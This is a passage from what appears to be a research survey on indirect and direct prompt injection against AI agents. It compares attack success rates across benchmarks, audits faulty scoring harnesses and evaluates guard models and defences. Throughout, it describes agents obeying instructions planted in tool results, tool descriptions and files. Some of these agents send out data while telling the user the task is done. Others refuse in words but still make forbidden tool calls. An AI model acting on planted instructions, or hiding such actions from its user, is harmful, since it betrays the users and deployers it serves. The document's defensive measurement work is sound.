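| First tool result | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 |

The share of runs that reached the text fell from 90% at the first position to 35% at the second, because the agent had usually finished its work and stopped before then. Among the runs that did reach it, the share that obeyed went from 67% (12 of 18) to 57% (4 of 7), which is not a meaningful change with so few runs. A weak model that gives up before reaching the text also avoids the attack by accident.

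The first factor doesn't apply to direct injection, because the malicious text is in the request and the model always reads it. That would explain the gap in the DTap results, where the smallest Qwen model followed direct injections fifteen times as often as indirect ones, and the 9-billion-parameter model only twice as often. However, the direct and indirect attacks had different goals, so the formula may not explain the whole gap.

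The last column of the AgentDojo table, the ratio of ASR to tasks completed, gives a rough check on this explanation. Completing ordinary tasks takes much the same skills as reaching the injected text and carrying out the attacker's call. If the third kind of change, in obedience, played no part, ASR should rise in proportion to tasks completed. The ratio is nearly constant for the Qwen3 family, at 0.39, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.45 from the smallest model to the largest, so greater competence could account for most of the rise in ASR there.

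In Gemma 4, by contrast, the largest model completes roughly twice the share of tasks that the smallest does, but the number of successful attacks rises from 6 to 357. Greater competence alone can't explain a sixtyfold increase, so the larger model must also be much more likely to follow instructions it finds in data. One possible reason is that developers train models to follow instructions well, and a model that has learned this thoroughly may also follow instructions it should ignore.

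### Models that break the pattern

Qwen3.5-9B had an attack success rate of 12.3% on AgentDojo, compared with 20.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. On DTap, Qwen3.8-27B was much harder to hijack than Qwen3.5-9B by direct injection and somewhat harder by indirect injection, although it completed more tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is both larger and from a later release, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

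These exceptions are consistent with the formula. Both Qwen3.5 models complete more than 90% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so neither has much competence left to gain. Once a model nearly always reaches the injected text and produces working calls, any remaining difference in ASR comes from how often it obeys that text, which can rise or fall with model size. The order reverses on DTap, where the larger Qwen3.5 model was easier to hijack by both routes. The two models completed only 60% and 67% of DTap's tasks, so competence could still affect ASR there.

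A third benchmark has more exceptions. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents on 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a server. They hid 56 kinds of indirect injection in files, settings and terminal output, and collected 26,220 attack runs without defences. A judge model decided whether each attack had influenced what the agent did. In the Llama family, ASR fell from 29.9% at 3 billion parameters to 22.0% at 8 billion. It also fell in Gemma 3, from 18.7% at 12 billion to 13.8% at 27 billion, but rose in Qwen2.5, from 20.9% at 14 billion to 25.7% at 32 billion.

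The 3-billion-parameter Llama completed only about 14% of users' tasks under attack, yet attackers influenced it more often than they influenced most of the much more capable models. Nguyen and colleagues also ran fixed checks for traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or an altered password. The model's ASR on these checks was 16.2%, nearly 14 points lower than on the first measure. This was the widest gap among all 19 models, probably because the model often obeyed the attacker but failed to complete the attack.

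### Small models against frontier models

INFUSE offers the best comparison between small models and large commercial ones, because it tested both on the same tasks and attacks. Its four models of 12 billion parameters or fewer had ASRs of 29.9%, 22.0%, 18.7% and 10.4%. Their average was 20.3%, compared with 19.6% for all 19 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 26.3% and GPT-5.4 12.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest, 8.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that as robustness.

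GPT-5's result shows how a model's competence can help an attacker. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a legitimate precondition of the task and carried it out along with the requested work. It completed 94% of the users' tasks while under attack. An office worker who received a correct summary from such an agent would have little reason to look for a missing payment.

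Across models, ASR correlated only weakly with scores on a standard knowledge test (−0.28) and more strongly with the average number of steps a model took when not under attack (about 0.50). A model that takes more steps probably reads more of the text an attacker could have planted. But within any single model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack, so the number of steps may simply reflect what kind of model it is.

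Frontier models had much lower attack success rates (ASRs) in a public competition where people wrote the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful tool call they had to trigger. In nearly all scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. ASRs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

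General ability was again only weakly correlated with ASR (−0.31), and with 13 models that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but Kimi's ASR was 4.8%, a little over half of Gemini's. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. The more capable Claude models were harder to hijack (ASRs of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%), the reverse of the trend in Qwen3 and Gemma 4. This fits the idea that once all models are competent enough to carry out the attack, their ASRs differ because some are more obedient than others.

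The competition's 0.5% and the 15.2% for small models on AgentDojo don't show that frontier models are thirty times safer, because the competition counts every attempt, including those by beginners and those that tried out a bad idea. When Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose only to 2.5%, so its lead is real. But participants had found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and those attacks worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

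The competition included no small models, so its results don't show how one would fare against the same attackers. In INFUSE, which includes both small and large models, the small ones weren't reliably easier to hijack. The low attack success rates came from particular developers' models, which a deployer who needs to run a small open model can't use.

### Training against injection

If obedience to injected instructions varies so much between models of equal ability, developers should be able to reduce it through training. For example, they can include resistance to injection in a model's general safety training, as the large laboratories do to varying degrees, or use a method such as SecAlign, which trains a model specifically to ignore instructions that appear in data.

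Claude Opus 4.5 has the strongest result for a trained model in these studies, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, but its developer's training involves many things and nobody outside the company can say which of them produced that result. Meta's SecAlign-70B, also in the competition, did not match the Claude and GPT models, which stood out from the other families. Dziemian and colleagues place it in a group of open models that were generally less robust. At 70 billion parameters, it is also far too large to count as a small model.

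Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an injected instruction at any of the five positions in the depth experiment. The paper credits this partly to real resistance and partly to the model calling few tools, which meant that the attacker's text often never reached it. On INFUSE, where an agent can't do much without running commands, the same model had an attack success rate of 8.4%.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to tell whether a command was the user's instruction or part of the data to be processed. To stop the classifier from relying on quotation marks, they reversed the link between formatting and role in the test data. It scored 0.92 on both models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation,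 scored 0.51. The models evidently carry information about which text is an instruction, but they still obey the wrong text.

Yu and colleagues then changed those internal states while the model was running. On a controlled set of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the ASR from 46% to 26% without affecting accuracy on ordinary tasks. In a separate test, it cut the use of malicious arguments from 88% to 12%, while accuracy on legitimate arguments fell by about one point. The attackers didn't know about the change and couldn't adapt to it, and the model's weights stayed the same. The experiment suggests that a small model could learn to resist more often, but it is weaker evidence that training would bring the ASR close to zero.

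The improvement may also cover only one attack route at a time. Adjustments that Yu and colleagues derived from one source of text worked poorly on attacks from another. Similarly, whatever IBM changed between Granite 3.2 and 3.3, the success rate of direct injections fell from 56% to 0%, while that of poisoned descriptions rose from 12% to 51%. A deployer who relies on training would have to retest every route after each release.

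### Which rates can be compared

The same model can look safe in one study and helpless in another:

| Model | Results without a defence |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 94% (direct injection, one call); 19.5% (AgentDojo) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% (AgentDojo); 22.0% (INFUSE) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% to 0%, by position of the injection; 33.8% (INFUSE) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% (depth experiment); 1.3% (competition); 8.4% (INFUSE) |

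Success rates differ partly because of how the attack reaches the model. Qwen3 8B read the attack on every trial in the one-call test, but on AgentDojo it had to find the attack first. The attacker's goal also matters. AgentDojo's attacks needed a specific tool call in a simulated bank or mailbox, while INFUSE's could often succeed with a single shell command. Some of DTap's attacks need no tool call, because the harm lies in what the agent tells the customer. These attacks succeeded 41% of the time in the customer-service and travel domains, and a check on tool calls would have no call to examine. Success rates also vary by domain, with indirect injection on DTap succeeding in 41% of medical cases and 15% of cases in the other six domains combined.

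In the depth experiment, requests for the same harmful action succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time, depending only on how the attacker phrased them. The paper compared each new phrasing only with the original, authoritative one, which succeeded 60% of the time. With 20 trials per phrasing, none of those differences was statistically significant. But the difference between the least and most effective phrasings, 5 successes against 15, is unlikely to be due to chance.

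Attack success also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own command-line agent and replayed them with the same model and task in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Part of that drop is probably chance, since they replayed only successful attacks, and some of those might also fail on a second try in the original agent. If the change in software explains the rest, an ASR describes a model together with its tools and instructions, and a deployer who changes either should expect a different figure.

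The most reliable comparisons are between models tested in the same study, with the same attacks delivered by the same route. In such comparisons, Gemma-4-12B was easier to hijack than Gemma-4-E2B, and Granite 3.3 resisted direct injection better than Qwen3 8B. Comparisons across studies support only rougher conclusions, and scoring errors add further uncertainty. Most of the small models tested without a defence carried out at least 5% of attacks on some route. The few that stayed below 5% on AgentDojo either completed few ordinary tasks or faced only one style of injection.

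## Whether the reported attack rates measure what they claim

A faulty scoring program can produce believable attack success rates. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an indirect prompt injection benchmark by comparing its source code with its data. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the original benchmark, but it followed none of 43 attacks when Shaw rebuilt the test.

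### Four defects in one benchmark

The audit found four faults in the harness, the software that sets up each test, runs the agent and scores the result:

1. The harness never delivered most of the attacks. It inserted the malicious text only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases, and nothing forced the test cases to use those phrases. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks (91%) never entered the environment. The harness raised no error and counted all of them as attack trials. A test that claimed to use 43 varied attacks was mostly repeating one crude attack that sat in a shared environment.
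2. It scored success by tool name. If the agent called any tool on the attacker's list, the harness recorded a successful attack without looking at the arguments.
3. It counted inability as over-blocking. All the test cases shared a handful of e-mails and files and one database table, so some legitimate tasks asked for files that did not exist. When those tasks failed, the harness blamed the defence for wrongly rejecting them. It treated a model that could not produce tool calls at all in the same way.
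4. It saved no traces, meaning records of each call, its arguments and its result. It kept only the final percentages, so nobody could have discovered the other faults from the published results.

One clue was that agents with no defence had a high false rejection rate, even though they had nothing that could reject a call.

### A legitimate query scored as a compromise

The second fault is easiest to see in a single run. Suppose a user asks an agent to open a checklist of suppliers and confirm that each one is in the company's database. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the checklist to extract the suppliers' bank details and e-mail them to an outside address. The agent ignores it and does its job:

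| What the agent does | Scored by tool name | Scored by arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the checklist | Not on the attacker's list | No match |
| Queries the database for the suppliers' names | On the attacker's list | No match, since no data goes to the attacker |
| Writes down which suppliers it found | Not on the attacker's list | No match |
| Verdict | Compromised | Resisted |

The attack and the legitimate task both need the database tool, so a scorer that checks only tool names can't distinguish them. An agent that did nothing would get a better security score than this one.

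Shaw's replacement rule counts an attack as successful only if a single executed call meets every condition set for that test case, including conditions on the call's arguments. For example, the agent may have to send an e-mail to the attacker's address. Shaw applied both scoring rules to the same 258 recorded attack runs. Scoring by tool name gave an ASR of 21.7% (56 runs), and scoring by arguments gave 1.2% (3 runs). In the 53 runs that only the tool-name rule counted, the agent had called a listed tool without doing what the attacker wanted.

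The 258 runs pool two models and include runs with defences switched on, so neither percentage is the attack success rate of an undefended model. But only the scoring rule changed between the two figures, so the eighteenfold gap is due to the scoring error alone.

Correcting the third fault had a smaller effect, lowering the false rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7% over 282 runs without attacks. The correction also seems incomplete. In Shaw's results, undefended GPT-5.6 Terra still has a false rejection rate of 7.7%, because the measure counts every legitimate task in which the agent failed to call all the required tools. A defended agent's rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the undefended rate.

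### What the corrected test found

The rebuilt harness gives each case its own mailbox, files and database. It does not start if the location specified for the attack does not exist, or if the legitimate task would never lead the agent there. Llama 3.1 8B reached the attacker's text in 41 of the 43 cases and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of them, so a failure to find the attack does not explain its attack success rate of zero.

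It is harder to tell how much of the original 62.8% (27 of 43 cases) was an error. Shaw blames it largely on undelivered attacks and tool-name scoring, but the old harness mostly presented one crude attack, while the new one presented 43 subtle attacks that take several steps. Llama may have obeyed the crude attack in some of the 27 cases, and nobody can count them without traces. Shaw claims only that a valid test does not reproduce the reported vulnerability.

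Shaw also tested two other small models on ten trivial tool-use tasks. The audited benchmark had reported that Gemma 4 12B was unable to use tools, with a false rejection rate of 100%, but in Shaw's test Gemma made valid calls on all ten tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote ordinary text instead of making any calls, and Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable. Neither model has a corrected ASR, so the evidence that small models are less vulnerable than reported comes from Llama alone. A corrected ASR for Gemma would be especially useful, because it had the highest rate of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues ran on AgentDojo.

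GPT-5.6 Terra, the frontier model in the study, followed one of the 43 attacks when undefended (2.3%). It sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was done. The difference between one successful attack and Llama's none is far too small to rank the two models, and Shaw calculates that 43 attacks are also too few to rank defences on a model this robust. A tester would need 62 attacks per defence even to reliably detect a fall in ASR from 60% to 35%.

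The audit has other limits. A single independent researcher did it on one harness, with five tools and attacks fixed in advance. Shaw doesn't name the benchmark, so other researchers can't check the audit against the original code. The paper also doesn't estimate how common the four faults are elsewhere, and Shaw calls making that estimate the most valuable next step.

### How much a zero rules out

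If a model's true ASR is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all 43 attacks fail is (1 − *p*)⁴³. At *p* = 8.2%, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval. Llama's 0% ASR is therefore compatible with any true rate from 0% to about 8%. With no successes in 929 attacks, the upper limit would fall to about 0.4%.

On AgentDojo, Xu and colleagues recorded 33 successful attacks in 929 for the same model, or 3.6%. A model with that true rate would resist all 43 attacks about 21% of the time, so this result doesn't conflict with 0 successes in 43. Nguyen and colleagues found a rate of 22.0% for the model on INFUSE. At that rate, all 43 attacks would fail only about 1 time in 40,000, so INFUSE and the 43-attack test must differ in their attacks, their tools or what they count as success.

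These calculations somewhat overstate the precision of large benchmarks. AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse 97 user tasks about ten times each, and a model that can't do a task at all will probably fail every case that uses it. Xu and colleagues accounted for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole user tasks instead of single cases.

The 8% limit applies only to static attacks, which are fixed in advance, like Shaw's 43. Adaptive attackers design their attacks with knowledge of the defence, and adaptive tests have found high success rates against many defences that had low rates in static tests.

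### Benchmarks that check arguments or final state

The tool-name fault does not affect AgentDojo, where ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes after each run. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's standard check requires the attacker's goal to be complete, with the right arguments. The fault also does not affect the one-call tests by Dolcetti and colleagues, because the attacker wanted a function that no legitimate task needed and the scorer checked its argument. The 94% for Qwen3 8B and the 38.4% for Gemma-4-12B are therefore unaffected.

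A paper can use a respected benchmark without using its scoring rule, though. *SecInfer* (2025) describes an AgentDojo attack as successful "if the attacker-specified tool is called". That may only be shorthand, but if the experiments used this rule, their attack rates could contain the error that Shaw found.

Strict scoring can also understate how often an agent is fooled, because an agent that tries to pay the fraudster but mistypes the account number counts as having resisted. *Render Before Reading* therefore adds a relaxed measure that includes attempts with wrong or missing arguments. The difference between the two measures matters more for small models, which often get arguments wrong. The strict rate better indicates what an attacker would gain today, while the relaxed rate gives some indication of what might happen after an upgrade to a more competent model.

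AgentDojo's rates are more exposed to a milder version of the delivery problem, because a weak agent may give up before it reaches the planted text. Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate (ASR) of 3.6% probably includes many such trials, since the model completed only 20.6% of ordinary tasks. It looks far more capable in Shaw's test, where it completed 11 of 12 legitimate tasks. But Shaw counts a task as complete once the agent has called every required tool, even if the arguments are wrong. The audit criticizes the same shortcut when it inflates ASR.

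A model can also have an ASR of zero because it is unable to complete tasks. With a defence called DRIFT, no attacks succeeded against four of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, but those four completed fewer than 10% of the users' tasks while under attack. Xu and colleagues attribute these zeros to inaction. Caution can also lower the ASR. In one set of trials in *Render Before Reading*, it was zero partly because agents put off financial actions when the instructions were vague. Agents did this less often when the system prompt encouraged them to act on their own, so the zero may not hold for a deployer who uses such a prompt to make an agent more useful.

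### When a language model keeps the score

INFUSE and DTap relied on language models to judge whether attacks had succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what a judge's mistakes do to a reported rate. If the true rate is α, the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of failed attacks, then on average

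reported ASR = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

The same formula applies to tool-name scoring. On Shaw's 258 runs, it correctly counted all 3 real successes (*t* = 100%) and wrongly counted 53 of the 255 failures as successes (*f* = 20.8%), which gives a reported attack success rate of 21.7%.

Judging errors distort low attack success rates the most. A judge that recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes would report a true rate of 40% as 39%, but a true rate of 2% as 6.7%. When a guardrail has reduced successful attacks to almost none, most of the successes that such a judge reports will be false positives.

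Comparisons between models can be misleading when the judge errs differently on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a study of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules) in which a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

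These examples come from chatbots, and judging a list of tool calls is easier than deciding whether an essay is harmful. *MetaPI* (2026) also tells its judge not to count any action that matches the legitimate task, which addresses the tool-name fault. Still, a difference of a few points between two models on INFUSE or DTap could come from the judge alone.

### The same attack in a different place

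A benchmark usually puts its attacks in one part of the agent's input, and readers then treat the attack success rate as a property of the model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 13 models in AgentDojo. They added an attacker-controlled tool and put the same malicious text either in the tool's description or in the result it returned, keeping everything else the same, including the scoring.

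| Model | ASR, text in tool result | ASR, text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order when the attack text moved between tool results and tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so knowing which models resist attack text in tool results barely helps predict which resist it in tool descriptions.

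For most models, single-route tests miss little of the risk. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate through tool results with the higher of its two rates. The median gap was 1.4 percentage points, but the mean was 9.1 because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the total. Part of the gap may arise because an agent sees a tool's result only if it calls the tool. This can't explain why GPT-4.1 was much easier to hijack through results.

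Deployers can address this with fairly little testing. A model's weaker route in three of AgentDojo's settings predicted its weaker route in the fourth 76.9% of the time, so a test in one application gives some guidance for the next. The 95% interval is wide (60% to 92%), and the pattern did not carry over to models from a different provider. It may not hold after a model update either, since the small Granite models described earlier had opposite weaknesses one release apart.

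Tool names can change the ASR. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave neutral names to a benchmark's malicious tools, most of which had alarming names, without changing the harmful action. The ASR rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The original rates were too low, since a real attacker would choose the neutral names. On AgentDojo, where attacks misuse ordinary tools, giving those tools alarming names changed GPT-4o-mini's ASR by only half a percentage point.

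The same benchmark counts a call to a malicious tool as a successful attack even if the agent also refuses in its reply. Excluding those runs lowered GPT-5-mini's original rate from 47.6% to 36.7%. The higher figure is the relevant one for payments, because refusing in the reply does not reverse them.

### One run at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration once at temperature zero, which takes little compute and makes the experiment easy to repeat, but reduces each case to a yes or a no. An agent that would follow the instructions in a certain e-mail in 30% of runs at a normal temperature may well score as safe from it.

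Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each at each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more of them had a small chance of success. If agents behave similarly, a run at temperature zero may estimate the average rate quite well but miss many attacks that would eventually succeed if repeated.

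Repeated runs also show how much ASRs vary by chance. Karamchandani and colleagues happened to test two identical sets of inputs on GPT-5-mini, each with 203 cases run three times, and the ASRs differed by about 2 points. GPT-5-mini doesn't let users set the temperature, so a locally hosted model at temperature zero should vary less. Even so, a gap of a point or two between defences is weak evidence that one is better unless the study repeated its runs.

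### What a trustworthy report contains

A reader should be able to find the following beside any attack success rate:

- the route of the attack, what the attacker knows, and whether the attacks were static or adaptive
- the exact condition for success, stated in terms of arguments or final state, and whether failed attempts count
- how many attacks the harness delivered, how many the agent reached, how many it tried to carry out and how many it completed
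- the share of legitimate tasks completed with and without an attack, plus the undefended agent's failures beside any false positive rate
- counts as well as percentages, with a confidence interval and a separate tally of excluded runs
- the judge's error rates for each model, if a language model did the scoring
- the temperature, the number of runs and the number of attempts allowed per case
- saved traces, with the versions of the model, tools and test cases.

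The third item would have exposed the undelivered attacks immediately, and the last would have let outsiders find the rest. Shaw's harness saves every tool call with its arguments and records which defence, if any, blocked it, so anyone with the traces can apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the agent.

In this form, Shaw's result for Llama 3.1 8B would state that the model was tested without a defence against indirect injection through e-mails, files and database entries. Of the 43 static attacks delivered, 41 were reached and none was completed, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 8.2% for the attack success rate. The model completed 11 of 12 legitimate tasks, judged by tool name only. A deployer could use this result, though it is much harder to quote than "0%".

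## Tests of guard models and other filters

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers built most safety filters to check a chatbot's text, but an agent's tool calls can do damage even when its text is harmless. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested six large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as assistants in six regulated fields such as finance and medicine. The mock tools returned sensitive records to anyone who asked. In most runs the user wanted data that the assistant was not allowed to fetch, and often used a ploy such as claiming authority or inventing an emergency. Each scenario ran under a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Ordinary code recorded every attempted forbidden call, and a pattern matcher checked whether the final answer was a refusal. The experiment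 produced 17,420 usable runs.

A filter that reads only a model's answers would miss forbidden tool calls that the model makes before refusing in words. All six models sometimes did this even when the prompt stressed safety, in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), while Claude did so in 7% of its refusals. The filter would also miss a leak when GPT-5.2 blanked out personal details in its answer but passed the real ones to a tool, as it sometimes did.

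Some of these models may have fetched the data but then left it out of the answer. Leaving it out limits the harm from a call that reads data, but the same step would not limit the harm from a call that makes a payment.

Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs with malicious requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude called no tools in 74% of these runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 24%, compared with 11% to 15% for the others. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools.

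That seems too harsh, because making no call is often the right response to a malicious request. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so excluding the runs without calls excludes most of the good behaviour. The lower figures do show that a model which starts using tools on such a request rarely stops before the forbidden call. The study implies that filters have to check the calls, but it is weak evidence of how often a small agent would obey a planted e-mail, because it included no small models and its attackers were the users themselves.

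### How a guard model decides

Guard models are the mainstream open-source tool for content moderation, according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), and in that job they read a chatbot's prompt or answer. A guard on tool calls needs more, and Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write its task as a function:

verdict = *f*(proposed call, history, user's request, tool list)

In the invoice case, the proposed call contains the payee and the amount, and the tool list describes what `send_payment` does. The request shows that the user wanted only a summary. The history shows that the account number came from a stranger's e-mail. But the history also contains the fraudster's text, so the guard reads the same instruction that misled the agent.

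Many guards produce a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer picks the threshold above which a call counts as unsafe. Suppose the fraudulent payment scores 0.80 and a genuine first payment to a new supplier scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 blocks both, and one of 0.85 allows both. Only a threshold between the two scores blocks just the fraudulent payment, and the deployer doesn't know the scores in advance. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. A better guard produces less overlap between the scores of attacks and legitimate calls.

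### Five malicious calls in a thousand

Attacks are rare in most deployments, which makes false alarms more of a problem than they appear to be in a benchmark. Take 1,000 tool calls, of which 5 are malicious, and a guard that detects 95% of malicious calls. On average it raises about 5 true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
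|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 5 | about 100 | 5% |
| 1% | about 5 | about 10 | 32% |
| 0.1% | about 5 | about 1 | 83% |

With a 10% false positive rate, an office worker reviewing the alarms will see about twenty false ones for every real one, and will probably start dismissing them without reading them. If the application instead aborts the task at every alarm, it blocks about 100 legitimate calls to stop 5 bad ones.

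On a benchmark where half the calls are malicious, the same guard looks excellent because 90% of its alarms are real. Overall accuracy is also misleading. A guard that never raises an alarm classifies 99.5% of these 1,000 calls correctly, while the guard with the 10% false positive rate classifies only 90% correctly.

Deployers can reduce false alarms by checking fewer calls. If only 20 of the 1,000 calls are payments, including the 5 malicious ones, a guard that checks only payments would raise one or two false alarms at the same 10% rate. However, it would miss attacks that need only a web request.

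### One guard asked four questions

Dolcetti and colleagues tested eight defences on the four small models that they had attacked with direct injection and tool poisoning. Four of the defences used the same guard, IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.2, with a threshold of 0.7. Each put a different question to it:

| Question to the guard | Direct injection caught | Poisoned descriptions caught | Poisoned descriptions and code caught | False positives, no attack |
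|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user's query an attack? | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Do the tools contain an attack? | 22% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Does the call fit the query? | 41–93% | 17–23% | 8–76% | 11–13% |
| Do the tools fit the query? | 100% | 43% | 40% | 47% |

The first detector worked perfectly on the attack it was built for but was useless against poisoned tools because it was never given their text. The second caught every poisoned tool but also flagged 22% of clean tool lists. It flagged 22% of direct injections too, but these were almost certainly the same false alarms, since those attacks left the tools unchanged. The fourth flagged clean tool lists more often than poisoned ones, so its alarms were not evidence of poisoning. Dolcetti and colleagues suspect that the guard learned this kind of comparison from ordinary prose and could not transfer it to function definitions.

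They conclude that guard models do not yet seem viable because they are too narrow or raise too many false alarms. That is fair for the last two detectors. The first two, run together, would have caught every attack in the test, but with the 22% false positive rate. An office whose agent has a fixed set of tools could tolerate that rate more easily than the figure suggests, because it needs to scan the tools only when it installs or updates them, and a person can look into each alarm once. The perfect detection rates are less reassuring, because the test used only one wording of each attack.

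### Changing the tools before the agent sees them

The other four defences changed the tools or how the agent chose between them. The most successful, description rewriting, discards each tool's description and has a second model, the 8-billion-parameter Granite Code, write a new one from the tool's code. It reduced the success rate of both kinds of tool poisoning to zero on all four agents. When tool descriptions were poisoned, Qwen3 8B chose the right tool 4% of the time without the defence and 92% of the time with it. When there was no attack, the defence changed accuracy by at most two percentage points on three of the agents and lowered it from 66% to 55% on the fourth, Llama 3.2 3B.

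Rewriting does not protect against direct injection, and it requires access to the code, which a tool server run by another company may not provide. The rewriting model also reads whatever the attacker has put in the code. It resisted the one wording tested, but an attacker who knew about the model could write text to target it instead of the agent.

In the watermarking defence, the application uses a secret key to compute a code, adds it to the name of each legitimate tool, and rejects any call without a valid code. This stopped every call to the malicious function, even where the agent proposed it in more than 90% of trials. It also rejected 1% to 3% of legitimate calls on three models, and 50% on Llama 3.2 3B, because that model could not copy the codes exactly. A list of approved tool names, checked in ordinary code, would have stopped the same malicious calls without any copying, since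 the attacker's function had a new name. Neither method would stop the invoice fraud, which uses the office's own payment tool.

Two defences that need less computation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in some tests and raised it in others. Tool obfuscation replaces the names of functions and variables with meaningless ones. It cut the ASR on Qwen3 8B from 74% to 35% when both descriptions and code were poisoned, but raised the ASR of direct injection on Llama 3.2 3B from 58% to 87%. The other defence uses a small text-matching model to pick the tool most similar to the query. It cut Qwen3 8B's ASR from 95% to 21% under poisoned descriptions, but raised Granite 3.3 8B's from 51% to 99%. The matching model compares the query with the tools' descriptions, so an attacker can influence its choice by adding text to a description.

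### Guards on longer traces

Those tests involved a single call, but *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on traces of several steps. The researchers took traces in which agents had completed a task correctly, introduced a fault into one step of each, and cut the trace off there, so that the guard had to judge the call before it was executed. They used code to make each edit at a chosen position, so they knew where the fault was without relying on another model to find it. The benchmark has about 90 traces for each of 12 kinds of fault, which range from prompt injection and leaked passwords to missing units and calls to outdated tools.

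When asked only whether a trace was safe, five open guard models built for safety work, from the Llama Guard, Qwen and Granite families, approved 98% to 99% of the clean traces but detected few of the faulty ones. Chen and colleagues report overall detection rates of 11% to 19%, but these totals appear to include the clean traces by mistake. Their results for the individual faults average 4% to 14%. Llama Guard caught every leak of the user's personal details but only 2% of the injections planted in tool results. Detection of those injections ranged from 2% to 17% across the five guards.

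General-purpose models erred in the other direction, by flagging clean traces. Qwen3 1.7B flagged 99% of the faulty traces and 100% of the clean ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish faulty traces from clean ones. Qwen3 14B, Ministral 14B and GPT-5 mini also flagged more than 80% of clean traces.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When the prompt listed the risks to look for, Granite's guard went from catching 9% of injections in tool results to 85%, while its false positive rate rose from 1% to 14%. Llama Guard hardly improved. Some general models did best when they had to sort each trace into one of four families of risk or declare it clean:

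| Guard | Faulty traces detected | Clean traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 17% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 28% |

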